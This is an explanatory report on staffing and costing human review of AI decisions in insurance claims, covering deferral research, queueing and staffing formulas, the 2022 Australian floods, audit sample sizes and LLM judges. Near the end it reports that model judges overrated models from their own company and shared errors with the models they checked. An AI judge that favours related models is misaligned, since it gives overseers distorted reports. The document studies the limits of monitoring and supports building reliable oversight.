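Wu and colleagues also show that people should get the cases where they have the largest advantage over the AI, which aren't always the ones that are hardest for the AI. If photographs can't settle whether a roof leaked before the storm, a reviewer at a desk will do little better than the software, so the claim needs an inspection.

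### Training a system to choose

Researchers call this problem learning to defer: training a system to choose which cases go to people. Early versions assumed that a person was always available and applied the same penalty to every referral. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, added a queue, so that each post sent to a moderator delays the others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) used a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, to study deferral when some errors are more serious than others and each expert has a limited workload. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated reviewers who warm up, peak and then tire, and trained a system to stop sending hard cases to tired reviewers. The system outperformed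 methods that assume constant performance, though real reviewers may not tire in the way the simulation assumes.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) used real human judgments to compare methods of choosing which cases a person should review. The study took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for five conditions, and paired their readings with an existing AI model. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four counted as the correct answer. Each method could send 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the X-rays to the radiologist. The paper's method estimates what the radiologist is likely to report, whether that would change the decision, and how much the change would be worth. The table gives the extra correct decisions per 100 X-rays when all errors count equally.

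| How the system chose X-rays for review | 5 reviewed | 10 reviewed | 20 reviewed | 50 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a changed decision | 4.6 | 8.8 | 16.4 | 33.3 |
| The AI's uncertainty | 4.0 | 7.4 | 14.4 | 28.0 |
| Expected new information from the radiologist | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| A trained deferral model | 1.5 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 24.9 |
| At random | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 20.2 |

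When only ten reviews were available, choosing them well more than doubled the benefit of choosing at random. Choosing by simple uncertainty achieved most of that gain. The trained deferral model did worse than random choice at the three smaller budgets, although a different version came closer to the best method. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that a plain confidence rule cost 0.416 per day on their original river, compared with 0.567 for a risk model built from six kinds of signal. An insurer should probably start with a calibrated confidence score and add complexity only if it lowers costs on past claims.

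The gains won't be the same size for claims. The X-ray model was so weak that reviewing a random image improved the decision about 39% of the time, whereas an insurer's AI may be wrong on a few claims in a hundred. The radiologists also gave their readings without seeing the AI's answer, so the study doesn't measure any tendency to agree with it.

The most useful result for insurers is that review became almost worthless under every method, even at 50%, when Shah and colleagues changed the weights so that false alarms counted five times as much as missed findings. The radiologists had the same information as before, but it no longer changed which decision was best under those weights. An insurer that sets the weights for its own claims therefore also determines how much review there is.

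### Whose losses count?

The $8,000 in the refusal example is the harm to the patient, so an insurer that counts only its own losses would use a very different number.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans that mostly serve older Americans. It found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of refused requests that year, and that insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. If a wrongly refused patient has the same 11.5% chance of appealing, the appeal always succeeds, and handling it costs the insurer $1,000, then leaving the mistake alone costs the insurer an average of $1,035, while correcting it costs $8,000. For the insurer, *L* is therefore about minus $7,000. The review that prevents $280 of harm to patients costs the insurer $244,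 plus $50 for the reviewer.

Wrongly refused patients presumably appeal more often than others, but leaving mistakes uncorrected stays cheaper than review until almost 90% of these patients appeal. For the review to pay for itself below that rate, lawsuits, fines and lost customers would have to cost an average of about $8,400 per uncorrected refusal, equivalent to a 1% chance of an $840,000 judgment.

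None of this is evidence that insurers reason this way, and their greater willingness to use AI for approvals than for denials suggests some caution. But tiers can favour the insurer without any bad intent. A manager who builds them from the company's record of past losses will find plenty of overpayments and hardly any wrongful refusals, because most wrongful refusals were never challenged. The tiers will then direct reviewers towards decisions that were too generous.

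The same figures suggest that the 5% error rate in the example is not unreasonably high. Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all refusals on appeal, although some reversals were partial or followed new evidence. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives newer figures, with insurers overturning 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace plans that individuals buy. Appeals remain rare in all three types of plan.

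An insurer could fix the problem by using the claimant's loss as *L*. That is right in principle, but someone at the insurer would still have to put a dollar figure on a delayed operation. A blunter solution is to put every proposed adverse decision in the high tier, whatever its score. This prevents anyone from reducing review by adjusting an estimate, but it will waste some reviews on obviously correct refusals, such as those of claims on policies that ended years ago.

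A rule that sends every adverse decision to human review should count as adverse not only refusals but also payments well below the amount claimed and claims that have waited too long. If a refusal triggers a 45-minute review and a payment triggers none, staff under pressure have a reason to pay a fraction of the claim or ask for another document instead.

### The example insurer's tiers

| Tier | Claims a day | Which claims | Human review | Minutes a day |
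|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,400 (70%) | Small, routine claims that the AI is confident about and proposes to pay in full | None before payment; auditors check a random 2%, at 10 minutes each | 280 |
| Middle | 440 (22%) | Larger payments, and small ones where the AI is unsure | 10 minutes before the decision | 4,400 |
| High | 160 (8%) | Every proposed adverse decision, plus the largest payments, new kinds of claim and claimants known to be vulnerable | 45 minutes before the decision | 7,200 |

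All these figures are assumptions. The high tier contains 8% of the claims and takes 61% of the review time, so its size largely determines the total cost.

A high tier of 8% of requests would be too small for many insurers. In KFF's newer figures, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard prior authorisation requests and marketplace insurers refused 18%. At 2,000 requests a day, a 12% refusal rate would put 240 refusals in the high tier, before counting any large payments or new kinds of claim. Reviewing those refusals alone would take 10,800 minutes a day.

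## How many reviewers does a given volume of claims need?

The example insurer's three tiers require 280 + 4,400 + 7,200 = 11,880 minutes of review each working day. Each reviewer does 360 minutes of review a day, so the insurer needs 33 reviewers working each day. If every low-tier claim also got a ten-minute review, it would need 71, so the tiers save more than half the labour.

The insurer needs more than 33 reviewers, though, because claims arrive unevenly. The hours that reviewers spend idle on a quiet Monday can't be used on a busy Tuesday, and with no spare time to catch up, the backlog from each busy spell would remain. The number of extra reviewers needed depends on how uneven the arrivals are and how long claimants can wait.

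### Why waits grow near full capacity

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects the size of a backlog to the time people wait. The average number of open files equals the number that arrive per day times the average number of days each stays open. The example insurer sends 600 claims a day to a reviewer before deciding them. If 1,200 of these files are open on average, each takes an average of two working days. The law holds whatever order reviewers work in, so a regulator can use it to check an insurer's reported turnaround time. An insurer that receives and decides 600 such claims a day and always has about 6,000 open is taking ten days on average, whatever it reports. (While a backlog is still growing, the law is only a rough guide.)

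Utilisation is the workload divided by the number of reviewers on duty. Singh and colleagues calculate it as the number of cases arriving, times the share sent to people, divided by the number of reviews the team can complete. The example insurer reviews 628 files a day, including audits, at an average of 19 minutes each. A team of 39 could complete about 740 a day, so its utilisation is 85%. At 100% or more, the queue grows without limit.

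Waits become long well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time a file waits before anyone opens it:

*W* = *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *t*

Here *u* is utilisation, *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean, and *t* is the average time the team takes per file when it works as a single unit. The first factor is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Going from 50% to 55% makes waits about a fifth longer, while going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles them. The second factor grows when review times vary more, because one very long file delays every file behind it.

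### The square-root rule

The usual way to set the number of extra reviewers is the square-root staffing rule:

*N* = *R* + *b*√*R*

*N* is the number of reviewers on duty, *R* is the workload, and *b* sets how often files have to wait, with a higher *b* meaning fewer waits. The square root appears because random ups and downs partly cancel out. If claims arrive independently, ten times as many claims produce fluctuations only about three times as large. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) shows that under this rule the share of files that have to wait settles at a level that depends only on *b*, which is about half for *b* = 0.5, 22% for *b* = 1 and 3% for *b* = 2. The result is exact only for very large teams, but *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which applies the rule to nurses, notes that it is also a good approximation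 for small ones.

With *b* = 1, the example insurer needs 33 + 5.7 = 38.7 reviewers on duty, which rounds up to 39. If each is away on 15% of working days for holidays, illness or training, the insurer has to employ about 46.

| Claims a day | Workload | Reviewers on duty (*b* = 1) | Utilisation | Review cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33 | 39 | 85% | $7.80 |
| 4,000 | 66 | 75 | 88% | $7.50 |
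| 20,000 | 330 | 349 | 95% | $6.98 |
| 200,000 | 3,300 | 3,358 | 98% | $6.72 |

An insurer with ten times the volume needs far fewer extra reviewers relative to its size, 19 for a workload of 330 reviewers instead of six for 33. But this saves only 82 cents a claim, and growth cannot bring the cost below $6.60 a claim, the cost of the review work itself. Although software may cost little more to run with ten times as many claims, human review costs almost ten times as much unless the insurer reviews a smaller share of the claims or spends fewer minutes on each.

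Either change has a much larger effect than growth. If high-tier reviews took 30 minutes instead of 45, the insurer would need 32 reviewers and pay $6.40 a claim, which is less than it could reach through growth alone. Shorter reviews may catch fewer errors, though. Giving every low-tier claim a ten-minute review would take 80 reviewers and cost $16.00 a claim.

### Work that comes back

The minutes per claim should include any later work that a bad decision causes. Suppose 5% of middle-tier decisions come back as complaints or appeals that take two hours each. This adds an average of six minutes to a ten-minute review, or 7.3 reviewer-days of work each day. The total workload is then just over 40 reviewer-days a day, so 39 reviewers can no longer keep up. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing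 the job by hand and the AI handles a large enough share of the work.

AI can reduce the average time per task and still make people wait longer. Suppose adjusters working by hand need an hour per claim, with a standard deviation of half an hour. With AI, each claim needs a ten-minute check, and one in ten needs another five hours of corrections. The average falls from 60 to 40 minutes, but handling times vary much more. If the adjusters were busy half the time before, a standard queueing formula gives average waits about 60% longer with AI. If they were busy 90% of the time, waits fall by almost half, because the time saved matters more to a team near its limit. Insurers that report only average handling time can't tell whether waits have risen or fallen.

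### The cost of specialists

The figure of 39 assumes that any reviewer can take any file. If the insurer has one team for the high tier and another for everything else, the workloads are 20 and 13, and the rule gives 25 and 17 reviewers, or 42 in total. The split requires three more people, at a cost of $1,200 a day, because a reviewer in one team can be idle while files wait in the other. If the insurer also divides the high-tier team into four specialties with equal workloads, each needs eight reviewers, and the total rises to 49.

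Two specialist teams need more staff, but they don't have to be much faster than generalists to make up for it. If both teams worked 8% faster, for example by finishing a 45-minute review in under 42 minutes, 39 reviewers would be enough again. Some files need a specialist anyway, since an auditor of spoiled-food claims can't judge whether a patient needs an operation. A cheaper compromise is to train a few people to do both jobs and move them to whichever queue is longer.

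### Storms and other surges

The square-root rule suits call centres, where a wait of several minutes is a failure, but claims have deadlines of days, weeks or months. If the example insurer had only 34 reviewers, a file would wait an average of 15 minutes according to the Erlang C formula, which is standard for this kind of queue and which van Leeuwaarden and colleagues also set out. No claimant would notice that wait, so having 39 reviewers instead of 34 would make almost no difference on ordinary days.

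Claims don't arrive independently, however. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, found that calls to New York City's 311 information line varied much more than independent arrivals would, especially at busy times. In data like these, the cushion has to grow roughly with the 0.6 power of volume instead of the square root. At ten times the volume, the example insurer would then need 354 staff, only five more than the 349 calculated for independent arrivals. But they also describe a case where a common cause raises or lowers all arrivals by the same percentage, which requires the cushion to grow in proportion to volume.

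A storm is one such common cause. An insurer with ten times as many homes in the same region gets ten times as many storm claims, so being large helps only if the homes are in different places.

Suppose a storm triples the example insurer's volume for ten working days, with the same mix of tiers. Each day's claims then need 99 reviewer-days of work. The 39 reviewers complete 39, so the backlog grows by 60 reviewer-days a day and reaches 600. After the storm, the daily workload returns to 33 reviewer-days, which leaves six to spare. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 100 working days, or nearly five months.

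| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation before the storm | Average wait on ordinary days | Backlog after the storm, in reviewer-days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 97% | 15 minutes | 650 | 650 |
| 36 | 92% | 3 minutes | 630 | 210 |
| 39 | 85% | Under a minute | 600 | 100 |
| 45 | 73% | A few seconds | 540 | 45 |

The team of 34 looks efficient before the storm but needs more than two and a half years to recover from it. An insurer should therefore choose its staffing level mainly by how quickly it wants to recover from a surge.

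To handle the storm without a backlog, the insurer would have to employ 60 more reviewers all year, at a cost of $6 million. The labour to clear the backlog would cost only $240,000. Temporary staff are therefore much cheaper, provided the insurer can find people who know how to do the work.

Surges can also overlap. In a year of 250 working days, 39 reviewers have 1,500 reviewer-days to spare, and each storm uses 660 of them. A third storm in the same year would leave the insurer with unfinished work at the end of the year. Parliament of Australia's *Policyholders' experiences with insurers' claims processes and handling* describes a similar year, 2022, when four major floods led to more than 300,000 claims while many from six declared disasters in 2021 were still open.

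### What happened in Australia

The first of these floods hit Queensland and New South Wales in February and March 2022. The Insurance Council of Australia, the industry's own association, commissioned Deloitte's *The new benchmark for catastrophe preparedness in Australia* (2023) to review how insurers coped. Insurers received about 242,000 claims, more than six times the average for declared disasters since 2016. They closed 84% within a year, leaving 39,334 open.

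A shortage of claims staff can't explain all of this. Houses had to dry out, builders and materials were scarce, and a claim can stay open during repairs long after the insurer has agreed to pay. Deloitte couldn't measure how much each cause contributed, because the insurers hadn't recorded the necessary data. But delay was the reason for 44% of the complaints.

Insurers increased their claims workforces by 19% to 87%. Some had planned to use outside firms, but at least two reported that those firms handed claims back because they didn't have the capacity either. An outside firm that serves several insurers adds little capacity if the same flood leads to claims at all of them.

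The *Inquiry into insurers' responses to 2022 major flood claims* (2023) by ASIC, the country's financial conduct regulator, gives staff numbers for six large insurers. The last two columns below are the report's case numbers divided by its staff numbers. External disputes are complaints that customers took to the independent ombudsman.

| Year | Permanent claims staff | Temporary claims staff | Claims per claims worker | External disputes per person handling them |
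|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7,779 | 173 | 299 | 66 |
| 2020 | 8,071 | 571 | 261 | 64 |
| 2021 | 7,846 | 1,014 | 258 | 68 |
| 2022 | 7,965 | 2,157 | 251 | 101 |
| First half of 2023, at a yearly rate | 8,349 | 1,667 | 267 | 140 |

The average number of claims per worker, the usual measure of caseload, was the lowest of the four years in 2022 and 16% lower than in 2019, yet service broke down that year. A yearly average does not show the weeks when most of the claims arrived. It also counts a flooded house the same as a cracked window, and a temporary worker in their first week the same as an adjuster with 20 years of experience. Permanent staff grew by only 2% between 2019 and 2022, while temporary staff rose from 2% of the total to 21%.

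Dispute handlers were under much more pressure. Their caseload rose by about half in 2022 and by early 2023 was more than double its 2019 level. This matters to any insurer that relies on appeals to catch the AI's mistakes, because appeals arrive months after the surge, when managers may already be releasing the extra staff.

In a follow-up of seven insurers that began in August 2024, ASIC found that claims had risen significantly in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the number of claims staff had done so only in 2023 and 2024. Staffing for internal complaints still hadn't kept up, although the figures exclude some frontline workers who also handle complaints.

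### How long the law allows

A backlog that is harmless for one kind of claim can be illegal for another. Since 2026, a US federal rule has required most publicly funded health plans to answer urgent prior authorisation requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. When the government finalised the rule, some plans had up to 14 days to answer a standard request (Axios, 2024).

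The deadlines don't apply to marketplace plans sold on the federal exchanges, according to TechTarget, and plans can sometimes extend the standard deadline, according to JD Supra. Where the government pays Medicaid providers directly, a state's shorter limit takes precedence, according to NHeLP (2025), a US health law advocacy organisation. Medicare Advantage plans must decide as quickly as the patient's condition requires, which may be sooner than the seven-day maximum.

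Seven calendar days usually contain five working days. If the example insurer handled only such requests and took them in order of arrival, its 39 reviewers would start missing the deadline on new requests once more than 195 reviewer-days of work were waiting. At triple volume, the backlog would reach that size early on the fourth day. A health insurer's surge would more likely come from an epidemic or a failure of its software than from a storm. Urgent requests allow even less time. One that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday is due at 5 p.m. on Monday, so the insurer needs weekend reviewers or has to finish all of Friday's late requests on Monday.

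Property insurers usually have longer to decide a claim. Under the industry code that applied to the 2022 floods, Australian insurers had four months. The limit would have been 12 months if the Insurance Council had declared an "extraordinary catastrophe", but it decided not to because it didn't expect this to help customers. Insurers also had to update customers every 20 business days, and many didn't. ASIC's rules gave them 30 days to resolve an internal complaint, which they managed in 94% of cases.

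If the example insurer took files in order, a new file would wait about 15 working days to be opened at the peak of the backlog. That wait is well within a four-month limit but more than twice the limit for a standard prior authorisation request. A health insurer therefore needs more spare reviewer capacity than a home insurer with the same average workload.

### Who waits

An insurer with a backlog has to choose which files to review first. Taking files as they arrive is simple and treats everyone alike, but an urgent medical request may then wait behind a minor property dispute. Taking the files with the nearest deadlines first avoids fines. Taking the shortest files first reduces the number of open files fastest, so managers whose bonuses depend on that number have an incentive to choose it. The previous section's method, ranking reviews by the harm they prevent per minute, makes the best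 use of limited time on any given day. Over several weeks, though, reviewers who follow any fixed ranking may never reach the files at the bottom.

Suppose the example insurer puts the high tier first during the storm, since this tier includes every proposed refusal. High-tier work alone triples from 20 to 60 reviewer-days a day, more than all 39 reviewers can do. The high-tier backlog grows for the ten working days of the storm and takes another 11 to clear, so nobody opens a middle-tier file for 21 working days. By then, a new middle-tier claim waits about 28 working days. High-tier claims wait five or six days at most, compared with 15 for all claims if reviewers had taken files in order. The priority rule only moves the delay to other claimants, because the total backlog still takes 100 working days to clear.

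ASIC also found that after the floods, insurers moved staff from other teams to flood claims, which contributed to delays in other claims. Australia's financial ombudsman reported that the main increase in complaints about general insurance came from these everyday claims, not from disasters.

An insurer can limit this by raising a file's priority as it ages or by reserving some reviewers for the lower tiers. It should protect the audit sample in the same way. Audits are easy to cut in a crisis because no claimant is waiting for one, and Deloitte reports that most insurers relaxed their quality checks as claims and staff numbers grew. But the example insurer's audits take less than one reviewer-day on a normal day and just over two during the storm. Cutting them saves very little, at a time when both the claims and many of the staff are new.

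Putting refusals first can help the people refused. One Australian insurer gave priority to claims from customers whose policies excluded floods, because these customers needed proof of refusal to apply for government money. It paid for their temporary accommodation while it reviewed the claims. They were better off getting a correct refusal quickly, but they could have lost their houses if the refusal was wrong.

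### Waiting or going without review

The other way to shorten a queue is to send fewer claims to it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies a system that sends a case to a person if the case's risk score is above a threshold. As in the queue model from Saketos and colleagues, the best threshold rises with the backlog. But it falls when the AI becomes less reliable, because more of its decisions need checking.

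A storm creates reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, because reviewers are busiest just when unusual damage and new kinds of fraud make the AI less reliable. Wang and Rachev also show that beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no threshold can both keep errors at an acceptable level and stop the queue from growing. On a normal day, the example insurer has six spare reviewer-days, enough for 216 more ten-minute reviews, or about 15% of the low tier. If the AI became unreliable on 20% of low-tier claims, the insurer would have to leave some of them unchecked or let the backlog grow.

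During the storm, the team of 39 would fall behind even if all middle-tier claims were paid automatically, because the high tier and audits would still need 62 reviewer-days a day. The backlog would be 233 reviewer-days instead of 600 and would take 39 working days to clear, but 13,200 payments would go out without review.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes the opposite approach for AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences. An institution limits its reviewers' total hours, for example to 100 a week, and any work beyond that waits. The limit has to apply to hours actually worked. If the institution instead accepts an estimated 100 hours of files and requires reviewers to finish them all, any underestimate leads to overwork or rushed reviews. The proposal protects the quality of each review but makes claimants wait longer.

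For a home contents claim with months to spare, waiting for a proper review seems better than doing a token one. Prior authorisation has a legal deadline, so those requests can wait only a few days. If a health insurer can't review a proposed refusal in time, the safest choice for the patient is to approve the treatment. This would cost the insurer money, giving it a reason to employ enough reviewers.

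### Where reviewers come from

All of these calculations assume that new reviewers add capacity immediately. They reduce it at first, because experienced reviewers have to train them. Suppose the example insurer hires 20 people on the day the storm ends. Each needs 30 working days of training and takes up a quarter of an experienced reviewer's time. Training therefore uses five of the six spare reviewer-days available each day, and after six weeks the backlog has fallen only from 600 reviewer-days to 570. The new reviewers then help clear the rest in 22 days. Hiring cuts the recovery from 100 working days to 52, but during the first 30 the backlog falls more slowly than it would have without hiring.

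The Australian insurers tried to shorten this period. They added more than 2,200 people in claims and complaints, most with no experience of the work, and generally cut or relaxed their training. Deloitte found that this affected customers, particularly at the start. Insurers without a proper training programme relied on experienced staff to coach newcomers while also handling record numbers of calls. The better-prepared insurers had given existing staff refresher courses before the disaster season, when there was time.

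People can be trained for emergencies in weeks, but learning to judge a disputed liability claim takes years, and automation may remove the work that people used to learn on. Junior adjusters traditionally started with small, simple claims, and the example insurer now pays 1,400 of those a day automatically.

People in the industry disagree about how serious this is. Joost (2026), in *AI Doesn't End the Rite of Passage; the Grind Wasn't the Teacher*, argues that routine work never taught people the job. In Snape (2026), *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?*, the claims chief of the insurer MSIG USA suggests that technology could greatly speed up adjusters' development, but also that the standard for entry-level staff is rising. Both could be right about talented people with good teachers, but an adjuster who has always seen the AI's answer first has had little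 practice at forming an independent view, the skill a reviewer most needs.

If two of the 20 or so high-tier reviewers leave each year and a replacement takes five years to train, then by Little's law the insurer needs ten people in training at all times. Each trainee could spend an hour a day deciding low-tier claims without seeing the AI's answer. At ten minutes a claim, the ten trainees would decide 60 claims a day at a cost of about $670, or 33 cents for each claim the insurer receives. If the insurer picks these claims at random, it also gets three times as many independent checks on the low tier as the 28 daily audits alone provide. An experienced reviewer would have to review the claims on which the trainee and the AI disagree, since the trainee will often be wrong.

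## What does automated checking cost as volume grows?

Human review costs the example insurer at least $6.60 a claim however large the insurer grows, so it has an obvious reason to have software do more of the checking. An automated checker is a second AI system that grades or re-examines the first one's decisions. The insurer pays for each check, so this cost rises with the number of claims. It also needs people to measure how often the AI is wrong, and the amount of work depends on how many kinds of claim it measures separately. Whenever it changes a model, a vendor or a prompt (the instructions the model receives), it has to test the system again.

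### The price of a check

The daily bill for the software is

claims × checks per claim × tokens per check × price per token

A token is a piece of text averaging about four characters. Going by the examples in *Pricing*, the AI company Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, a claim file with 100 kilobytes of text comes to about 25,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If the checker reads the file once and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the check costs 14 cents, with 10 cents for reading and 4 cents for writing. A ten-minute human review costs about 80 times as much.

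The table applies the same assumptions to other models, with prices for the GPT models from OpenAI's *Pricing*.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One check | 2,000 claims a day | 200,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.35 cents | $7 | $700 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.74 cents | $15 | $1,480 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 14 cents | $280 | $28,000 |
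| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 28 cents | $560 | $56,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 35 cents | $700 | $70,000 |

The choice of model changes the bill by a factor of 100, as much as the difference in volume between the last two columns does. Both companies charge half price for work that can wait, such as overnight audits.

The cost also rises with the number of checks. In *InsClaimBench*, the models answered a separate request for each rule and each later judgment, up to 28 for an average claim, which would cost $3.92 at 14 cents each. Most of that cost comes from rereading the same file. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal price when Opus 5.5 rereads stored text, which would reduce the cost to about $1.38 per claim.

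Long medical files cost more to check, especially on the cheapest model. Haiku 5.5's prices rise fivefold for inputs over 100,000 tokens, so checking a 125,000-token file costs almost 7 cents, 19 times as much as checking a 25,000-token file. Still, software prices have fallen quickly. The 14-cent check would cost 53 cents on Claude Opus 4.1, an older model that is still listed.

### Somebody has to read the flags

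Suppose 14 of the 1,400 claims that the example insurer pays automatically each day are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of errors flags about 11 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,386 claims, that adds 69 false alarms. Reviewers then have about 80 flags a day, of which 14% are correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 2.2 reviewer-days and costs about $890, more than four times the $196 that the insurer pays for the automated checks.

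The checks and reviews together still prevent more harm than they cost, about $2,350 a day compared with about $1,090. This estimate uses the earlier figures of $300 of harm per wrong payment and a 70% catch rate for reviewers. With those figures, reviewing a flagged claim prevents $29 of harm on average, compared with $2 for a claim picked at random.

That result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the checker wrongly flagged more than about 13% of the correct payments, it would cost more than it saved. The checker also becomes harder to justify as the first AI improves. If the first AI made a fifth as many wrong payments, the checker would still raise about 72 flags a day, but only 3% of them would be right, and reviewing them would cost $800 to prevent $470 of harm.

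On a normal day, the flags also use more than a third of the insurer's six spare reviewer-days. If the flags tripled along with the claims during the ten-day storm from the previous section, clearing the backlog would take about 177 working days instead of 100.

### How many claims does it take to measure an error rate?

The number of flags doesn't tell the insurer how often its AI is wrong, since most flags are false and some errors get none. For that it needs people to check a random sample. The sample size is

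*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *E* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. Estimating a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes 3,012 claims. At 28 audits a day, the example insurer would need 108 working days. The work takes 84 reviewer-days and costs about $33,500.

The formula doesn't include total volume, so an insurer with 200,000 claims a day needs the same 3,012 reviews as one with 2,000. A small group of claims needs fewer, about 1,500 if it has only 3,000 claims a year. The work grows in proportion to the number of segments, which are groups of claims that the insurer measures separately, such as storm damage or dental bills. Separating them is useful because accuracy can differ between them. One model in *InsClaimBench* made the right payment decision on 87% of motor claims but only 70% of medical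 ones. Twenty segments at 3,012 claims each require 60,240 reviews, which would cost about $669,000 and take more than eight years at 28 a day.

The cheapest option is to accept a wider margin of error. Because *E* is squared, widening the margin from half a point to one point reduces the sample to 753 claims per segment, or 15,060 in total. The insurer would then know that the error rate is probably between 1% and 3%, which may be enough to decide whether a segment belongs in the low tier.

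If auditors find no errors in *n* claims, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, by the rule of three. After 300 claims without an error, the rate could be 1%, because a system that gets 1% of claims wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right.

These calculations also assume that the auditors are right. The claims experts in *InsClaimBench* got 3% of payment decisions wrong, and an auditor who did the same would report a 3% error rate for a perfect AI. A second opinion helps with this problem, while a larger sample doesn't. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), graders scored an AI's reading of synthetic claims on ten measures, and a project lead could settle any case where they differed by two or more points out of five. An insurer could send every claim on which the auditor and the AI disagreed to a second auditor. That would be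 about 5% of the 3,012 claims and would take four more reviewer-days, but it would miss errors that the AI and the first auditor share.

### Can an AI model replace the auditor?

An "LLM-as-a-judge" is a large language model that grades another model's work. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such judges with doctors on five clinical tasks. The table shows how often the best of three leading commercial models gave the same score as a doctor, and how often doctors agreed with each other.

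| Task | Best commercial model | Doctors with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency department cases | 91% | 88% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 87% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions | 84% | 95% |
| Written clinical reasoning | 82% | 77% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, scored out of 19 | 68% | 67% |

The table overstates how well any single model performs, because the best model differed by task. On the landmark cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with doctors 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge's strictness also varied by task. Claude gave the lowest scores on the diagnostic puzzles and the highest on the emergency cases. Newer models may do better, but an insurer can't assume that a judge that works for invoices also works for medical records.

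Buckley and colleagues trained a small model on expert data from between two and 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with doctors by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead gave mixed results and worsened results on one task.

Other research finds a similarly wide range in how closely LLM judges agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which the correlation between LLM judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models and put 27 in its top tier, for models that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

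All such figures depend on which people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 text summaries rated by both experts and online crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. Insurers can most easily compare a judge with their own past decisions, but a judge that agrees with 95% of those may have learned to repeat wrongful refusals that nobody appealed. Decisions by independent experts or an ombudsman would be a better standard.

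### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is useful only if it is right where the first is wrong. If both decide whether to pay, both have error rate *p*, and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, then the second model's catch rate is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If both models had a 1% error rate and their errors were uncorrelated, the second would catch 99% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.39, it would catch 60%. The 80% catch rate in the example above would require a correlation below about 0.2.

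The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority vote of 100 people counted as the right answer. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that level of correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

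Some of those sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. But the pattern also appears in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. If every model gets a claim wrong, no voting scheme can correct it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

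Better models may still miss each other's errors, because they tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When models judged other models, they overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made largely the same mistakes, so using one after the other brought only small gains.

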